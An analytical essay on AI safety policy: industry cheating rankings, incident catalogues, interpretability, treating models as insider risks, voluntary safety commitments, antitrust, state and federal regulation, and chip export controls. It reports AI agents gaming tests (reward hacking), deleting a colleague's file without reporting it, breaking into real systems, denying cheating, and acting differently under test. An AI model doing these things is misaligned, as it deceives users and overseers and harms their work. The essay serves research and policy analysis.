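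Cheating by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is a more serious failure. An agent might alter a program's tests so that the program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

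InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Rates also vary within companies. Among Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

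The low rates show that developers can make cheating rare and still have a competitive product. Market pressure may explain these rates, since both leading companies sell heavily to programmers, who soon learn to distrust an agent that fakes its results. But both companies also employ large safety teams, whose work could be the reason instead, and the tracker's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Market pressure also hasn't stopped other companies from selling models that cheat in half of all runs.

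A public ranking could strengthen the market's effect by giving buyers information they would otherwise lack. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it, so the user saw only that the task was finished. Businesses can use the ranking to avoid such a model before they lose any files, which gives developers a reason to score well. Developers can't easily train a model specifically to pass the test, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private.

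### Failures that customers cannot see

Users' complaints give a distorted picture of what goes wrong with AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. About 43% describe an agent that did more than the user asked, and 17% describe destructive actions. Only 15 reports mention a backdoor, a secret way into a program. Backdoors may be that rare, but users can only report the ones they find.

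*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond the task and used some form of deception. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

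Christiano, whose research helped start training from human feedback, is now among the people most worried about it. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

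Commercial pressure to reduce cheating could leave AI models with only the kinds of cheating that go undetected. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 training tasks, and the graders catch 90 of the cheats. If further training removes exactly those 90, measured cheating falls from 9% to zero and real cheating falls from 10% to 1%. Customers get a better product, but the training has rewarded the ten remaining cheats, which the graders missed.

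Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents respond strongly to what a grader appears to accept. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A business that runs a team of agents and checks only whether the tests pass therefore risks widespread cheating, and catching one cheat may not stop others. The experiments covered only cheating at tasks, so they don't show whether the same habit could lead to anything like a takeover.

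Developers can miss serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. No customers were involved, so none complained. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records that METR had requested. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

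METR also examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

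That finding weakens the case for relying on sales to make AI safe. Customers pay for more capable models, so the market is steadily removing the limits on capability that METR found most reassuring. Sales provide a weaker incentive to replace those limits with better safeguards, because buyers can't tell a model with good intentions from one that has merely behaved well so far.

### Treating a model as a possible traitor

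Businesses can use a model safely without trusting it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, the term security departments use for employees who could do damage with their access. Even a model that isn't malicious can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, as can any capable worker with access to important systems.

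Companies already limit what employees can access, record what they do and require a second person to approve large payments. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wants companies to apply similar rules to AI, with the controls outside the model so that it can't switch them off. He says every important action should leave a record that the model can't alter, no model should check its own work, and an authorized person should always be able to stop a model during a task.

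This is what disaster planners call mainstreaming. Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and appeals to a concern that security departments already have budgets for. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he repeated the argument in November to an audience at the Commonwealth Bank in Sydney. A bank has reason to want a record of who moved its money even if it has no view on AI takeover. Microsoft also has its own interest, since it sells security software and offers customers models from several developers.

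The same stop button that protects a bank from an agent's mistakes could halt a dangerous agent, so the business benefit and the reduction in risk come largely from the same controls. But a bank will buy controls strong enough for the losses it expects, and it has little reason to pay for ones that would hold against a model much better at hacking than its own staff. Nadella concedes that more advanced models will need more advanced containment. A customer's controls also don't affect what a model does inside the company that built it, where Anthropic's four incidents began.

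### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers need to know why a model misbehaved so they can fix the model and explain the incident to customers and governments. This need has changed research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how its models work. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

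One reason is that a common way of supervising models is becoming less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search that text for signs of trouble. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

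*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that could help by putting a model's internal state into words. That state is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns the list into a written description, and another copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about the state. Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

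That discovery makes good test results, such as low rates of cheating, harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

Lindsey gives safety reasons for the change, and the older goal had also proved very difficult. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. For an advocate, the change shows that outside money would add most to long-term methods. Companies with incidents to investigate will pay for tools they can use next year, but they have less reason to fund a method that might take ten years, even if only such a method could rule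 out hidden goals in a much more capable model.

### Promises to slow down

Safety measures that delay a release have a positive alignment tax, and competition makes it larger. In 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back a model if its safeguards weren't ready for what the model could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards for each threshold.

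Companies have since made these policies more flexible. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it can revise.

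Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do research on the best models. This argument has some merit, because if five equally advanced companies are racing and one stops, the first dangerous system may arrive only slightly later, and from a company that takes fewer precautions. But each of the five can use the same argument, so none of them stops. A promise that lapses whenever a rival ignores it also gives no protection in a race, when people most need it.

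The argument depends on how much safer the careful company really is. METR's October review weakens it by finding that Anthropic's models were safe mainly because their abilities were limited. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, a close observer of the industry, credits the company with taking stands that hurt it and with a relatively strong safety culture. He still considers that culture inadequate, and thinks even the best available company may not be good enough.

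Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that finds weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Such a system also saves money and doesn't delay a release, so building it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required a long wait.

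Thresholds are a harder test of commercial motives for safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds, including the one for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

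Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Such secrecy may slow a dangerous race, but it also leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

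Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that the evaluator METR is understaffed and has close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's later reviews contradicted Anthropic on important points, which suggests that it is more independent than Gyges feared. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

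### The lawsuit over slowing down

AI companies that would lose customers by delaying a release alone could agree to delay together, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI division), alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

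The subscribers will need evidence that the companies made an agreement, because similar public statements don't prove one. The suit can still discourage cooperation before any court rules, because company lawyers may advise against even harmless meetings. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work doesn't need to wait for one.

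Critics of an antitrust exemption reasonably fear that the largest AI companies could use safety as an excuse to agree on slower releases and higher prices, or to keep smaller rivals out. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance could make it easier for companies to share test methods and incident reports, which costs them little and leaves their customers no worse off. An agreement to delay releases is much harder to defend as a win-win, because the subscribers who sued want better models sooner.

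## AI policy supported for different reasons by different groups

A law can bind every AI company, so no company has to fear losing customers to less careful competitors. But passing one takes a majority of legislators, few of whom consider catastrophic risk from AI a top priority. Campaigners who do can look for allies with other worries about AI, such as biased software, lost jobs or harm to children.

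### Present harms and future catastrophe

People worried about AI's present harms and people worried about a future catastrophe have often argued with each other. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called fears of superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination that companies were already building into their software. Some of those worried about catastrophe thought such problems trivial compared with the loss of humanity's whole future. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that both camps stop debating which problem matters more and instead pursue work that helps with both.

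Baum describes three activities the two camps could share. They could encourage AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work, which many researchers saw as somebody else's job. They could do technical research that applies to both weak and powerful systems. Baum's example is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and colleagues on preventing unintended harm from AI, which people in both camps praised. They could also help governments hire people who understand AI, so that officials who learn the subject by regulating self-driving cars are in place when more advanced systems arrive.

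Baum suggests emphasizing present harms first, because researchers and officials already care about them, and expects the habit of caring to last as AI advances. The habit seems more likely to carry over than the skills. A researcher who has spent ten years measuring bias in loan decisions may care about society and still not know how to test a model for deception.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people focused on near-term concerns and people focused on long-term ones have good reasons to follow each other's work. Today's policies and research directions could affect what is possible decades from now, and people dealing with present problems could use the long-term group's forecasts.

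The names of the two camps also obscure what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels mix four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. The answers don't always go together. For example, software already in use could entrench inequality for generations. In November 2026, Christiano warned that an AI takeover, an extreme and uncertain event, was possible within three years.

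A coalition can still support a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability if its members disagree only about when that will happen. But if they disagree about how much proof to demand, they will probably keep disagreeing about any measure that costs money now.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas 2021) proposes that the two camps form incompletely theorized agreements, in which people support a specific measure while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea to explain how judges with opposed philosophies can decide cases together. One example in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein 1994) is protecting endangered species. Supporters can agree on a law even if one thinks people owe something to nature itself, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third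 hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine.

The United States Sentencing Commission, which sets guidelines for punishing federal crimes, worked in the same way. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and others to choose the punishments that would best deter crime. The members disagreed on the ranking, and nobody had data linking small differences in sentences to crime rates, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

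Agreements like this save time and spare people a fight over their deepest beliefs. The losing side loses only one decision and can hope to win the next. But people can still agree on a bad result. Sunstein admits that past criminal sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, which averaging them would preserve.

The agreement can also break down when a case arises that the supporters did not have in mind, and their reasons lead them to different conclusions. Suppose a dam would wipe out a beetle that no other species depends on, and scientists have already stored its DNA. The supporters who valued species as a source of medicines or for keeping ecosystems stable may accept the dam, but the supporter who thinks people owe something to nature will not.

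Stix and Maas likewise warn that such agreements on AI policy are potentially brittle, because nobody has worked out in advance how far they extend. For example, both camps might back a law that requires companies to publish their safety tests. If a company then releases a powerful model for anyone to download and modify, a campaigner who fears the power of large companies may welcome the release, while one who fears homemade biological weapons wants to stop it. The law they both backed doesn't settle whether such releases should be allowed.

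A sloppy agreement may also be only a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want the camps to agree on concrete measures, and suggest looking for them in military AI, AI-made disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse.

The evidence that unity helps groups influence policy comes from a few historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defenses remained largely agreed on what they wanted and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defenses. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in 2003 and may have lost political influence as a result. The missile case shows that a united group can influence policy, but it is weaker evidence for AI because those scientists shared a theory of deterrence as well as a goal. The AI camps would have to stay united without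 a shared theory.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In July 2025, a much broader coalition defeated a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by American states, which the House of Representatives had passed as part of a budget bill. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws was holding back American companies in their competition with China. Altman told senators it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025). The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025).

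Senators later made the ban a condition for federal money, so a state could keep regulating AI if it gave up certain subsidies. The amount at stake is disputed. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) puts it at $500 million in new funding. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

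The opponents included the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. They wanted different things. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the right of states to make their own laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children online and to keep her state's law against copying musicians' voices with AI. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wanted to hold the chatbot's maker accountable.

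The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) emphasized protecting consumers and workers. State technology officers worried about public services and data, according to StateScoop. AI safety advocates also opposed the moratorium, arguing that it was a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability.

The result was less secure than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Once its defeat was certain, nearly every senator voted against it, including Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass it.

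Cruz had nearly won a few days earlier, when he offered Blackburn a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for child safety and Tennessee's voice law. Blackburn backed out over the wording, and Cruz said the deal could otherwise have "passed easily". Cantwell thought the exceptions were worthless because the text would have shielded companies from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. But if the exceptions had satisfied Blackburn, the coalition could have lost its most important member, even though neither exception addressed catastrophic risk.

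The safety advocates may also have added little to the opposition. The governors and Blackburn had their own reasons to oppose the moratorium and far more influence over Republican senators.

### What the vote preserved

Very few of the state AI laws that the Senate preserved in July 2025 dealt with catastrophic risk. The Markup, citing Stanford researchers, reported that 43 states had enacted 131 AI laws since 2016. The laws that senators praised dealt with robocalls, deepfakes, self-driving cars and children's safety. California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, and New York's governor had not yet signed another.

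The vote mattered for catastrophic risk because three states then passed laws to address it. In September 2025, California required the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law that December. Illinois has since passed its own, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*.

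These laws are modest. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, which is far below most definitions of a global catastrophe. The main duty is to publish a safety plan and follow it, so a company with a weak plan can obey the law and still release a dangerous model. But a ten-year moratorium on such laws could have prevented even these requirements.

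### The fight over pre-emption since 2025

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Republican lawmakers were trying again to do this for AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

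Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these moves and the reply from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state law. The pressure may have worked anyway, since Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits over it from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

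In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill meant to offer both sides something. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the leading AI companies would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

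The FRONTIER Act, from the same two representatives, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the people and businesses that use AI.

The FRONTIER Act could split the coalition that opposed the moratorium in 2025. Congress would take over the three areas through which state laws against catastrophic risk mainly work, but many of the protections that Blackburn, the parents and the consumer groups wanted would survive. A senator who opposed the moratorium to protect children could therefore consistently support the Act. People worried about catastrophe would gain if the nationwide federal rules were stronger than the state ones, and lose if they were weaker.

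When explaining the bill in November 2026, Trahan called for a federal "floor" that would leave more protective state laws in place. That would keep the coalition together, though somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective. Congress had not passed a pre-emption statute by the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, possibly alongside a federal standard.

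### National security as the shared reason

National security can win over politicians who are unmoved by either biased software or human extinction. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for AI. The controls are meant to protect an American advantage, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

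Some people who fear an AI catastrophe support the controls for other reasons. Only a few companies can make these chips, so tracking the chips is one of the more practical ways to learn who could train a very powerful model. A lead over Chinese rivals could also give American companies time to be careful. If they are 12 months ahead, they can spend six months on safety tests and still be first, which they couldn't do with a three-month lead.

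Security officials, however, have a strong reason to keep a lead and much less reason to use it to improve safety. They may prefer to lengthen it by urging companies to go faster. Chinese leaders have more reason to build their own chips when they can't rely on American ones. Bucknall and colleagues also observe that the controls have affected AI cooperation between the two countries.

The interest in keeping chips from China has also weakened. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than any the controls had allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. People who had backed the controls to slow an AI race were relying on an interest that the administration was willing to trade for revenue.

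Smuggling weakens the controls too, since a buyer in one country can ship chips to another. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped, before export, with a way to confirm their location. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server with a code that only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip sold to a company there could not pass this test from Beijing, about 4,300 kilometers away, because the round trip would take at least 29 milliseconds.

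A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing, so it can't detect whether someone is training a dangerous model. It would still give governments a better record of where computing power is and practice with tamper-resistant hardware, both of which any later agreement to limit training would need. Nvidia objects that hackers could exploit built-in controls. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected security flaws in its chips, so a check that the United States imposes alone may make China less willing to accept a similar one in a treaty.

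Access to models before release is closer to what safety advocates want. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then test whether a model helps people attack a power grid or make a biological weapon before anyone can use it that way. Security agencies and people worried about catastrophe have nearly the same reason to want that test.

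The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

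This is the strongest evidence that the American government can stop a release quickly, which an outside evaluator such as METR can't do. It is also a good reason to worry about political control. An official who can withdraw a model because it is dangerous could also withdraw one because its maker has annoyed the president, and without published criteria the public can't tell which reason applied. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

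Early access could also speed up a race, because military and intelligence agencies would be among the first to see what a new model can do and might want more of that capability. A check before release comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is using the model privately. Congress could fix some of these problems by publishing the criteria and letting companies appeal to a court, but it can't easily make security agencies less interested in powerful AI.

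### What rivals could work on together

Rivals sometimes have reason to make each other's technology safer. The United States, for example, shared the basic design of its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues ask which parts of AI safety research rivals could likewise share without revealing sensitive information.

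They examine four areas of research for four dangers. Joint research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do harm.

| Area | Example of joint work | A danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | An inspector learns about secret hardware or security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on how to report AI incidents | A country bends the standard to favor its own companies |
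| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing center for safety research | A partner uses it to build something harmful |
| Evaluations | Developing tests of what models can do | A rival uses the testing methods to improve its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign planes photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols mostly record what every party already knows. Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products.

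A partner in joint work on verification tools could plant a flaw that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Their ranking is based on reasoning about each area, and they don't estimate how much any of the work would reduce risk. The safest topics could easily be the least useful, because a protocol that contains only common knowledge may change very little. Nobody on the team was from a Chinese institution. They can explain what Western governments might safely offer, but Chinese officials may have different fears, as their reaction to Nvidia's chips suggests.

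American and Chinese researchers already work together. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author. The governments started later, and AI first became a main topic at a meeting between the two presidents in 2023. Officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the presidents reached their agreements on nuclear launches, AI incidents and military AI between November 2024 and November 2026.

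The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is the closest of these to the work that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. They sensibly suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, each government will decide for itself what warrants a call. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, the US government could report it as an accident or hide it as an embarrassment. Neither country would lose any advantage in AI by agreeing beforehand on whether to report such cases.

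### Bootleggers and Baptists

When people support a policy for different reasons, the idealists among them can be accused of working for someone else's profit. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account of such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American communities banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they gained customers when the legal shops closed. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. Yandle argued that rules with both kinds of support are especially likely to last.

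The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act show the harm that can result when groups support a policy for different reasons. Environmental groups wanted cleaner power plants, and coal producers in the eastern United States wanted to keep selling high-sulfur coal. The producers accepted the goal of cleaner air but influenced the rules for reaching it. Those rules pushed new plants to install scrubbers even if they burned cleaner coal from the West, so the plants had less reason to switch to it. A simple limit on sulfur emissions would have let each plant choose the cheaper solution.

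In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's account to argue against AI safety regulation. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and freely available models. Altman had proposed a federal licensing agency for powerful models a month earlier. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

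The concern is reasonable because a fixed cost hurts small companies most. If a license cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, and a start-up with $20 million would pay half. The large company might be happy to pay if the license kept competitors out.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies. California applies the heaviest duties in its 2025 law only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Microsoft's and Meta's positions on the moratorium are also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account. If regulation mainly protected the largest companies, they should have wanted more state rules, but they wanted fewer. A defender of Andreessen could reply that they hoped for a single weak federal rule, which would suit them even better.

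Yandle's account applies to opponents of regulation too. Some sincerely worry about falling behind China, and their allies include investors like Andreessen who would make money if governments left AI alone. Knowing who profits from a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good, because somebody usually profits whether or not it is adopted.

How a company profits from a rule is more informative than whether it profits. DuPont sold the substitutes that replaced CFCs, so it made more money as the ban did more to protect the ozone layer. Eastern coal mines gained from a requirement that made clean air more expensive. An AI company that supports a difficult safety test because its models can pass it is in much the same position as DuPont. If it supports a costly application form that doesn't make models safer, it is more like the mines, and its allies in the safety movement should ask for a different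 rule.

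## When shared interests run out: costly measures, reversals and candour

A coalition can pass a law when each member benefits from it, but some measures against catastrophe benefit almost nobody enough to justify the cost. Popular measures can also lose support within a few years. An advocate who relies on other people's interests also has to decide how much to tell them about a measure's real purpose.

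### Measures that demand sacrifice

Baum describes how much sacrifice a measure demands using a scale by the researchers Tonn and Stiefel, which runs from doing nothing to an "extreme war footing", with society organized specifically to reduce the risk. The closer a measure comes to a war footing, the less likely anyone's present interests are to justify the sacrifice.

The same measure can fall at several points on that scale. Governments could blockade places such as Japan, Britain and the main islands of Indonesia to protect their populations from a pandemic. During a terrible outbreak, the islanders might ask for a blockade themselves. Baum thinks one imposed at the first alert would be safer but less welcome, and that a permanent one might be justifiable only for the sake of the far future.

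Covid-19 suggests that voters will accept more than Baum expected. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, when it had a few dozen known cases, and voters re-elected the government by a wide margin that October. But the danger was on the news every night and the closure was temporary. A permanent blockade would require people to give up most travel for generations to guard against a disease that might never arrive.

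Immediate nuclear disarmament is a harder case, because it could cause deaths as well as cost money. Many people believe that nuclear weapons deter smaller wars. Suppose that disarmament removed a 0.005% annual chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, but added a 1% annual chance of a conventional war that kills 50 million. On average, it would save 250,000 lives a year but cause 500,000 deaths. Someone who counts only present lives should then reject disarmament, but someone who also counts future lives might still accept it if they think the nuclear war could end civilization for good.

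Baum's other examples include drilling around supervolcanoes to draw off their heat. The project would produce geothermal energy as a co-benefit, but probably not nearly enough to pay for the drilling, and nobody has shown that it would work.

Baum also lists giving up a dangerous technology, which means losing its potential benefits. Biotechnology can help cure diseases, and AI can help with many social problems. This sacrifice was largely theoretical in 2015, but a bill now in Congress would require it.

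### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

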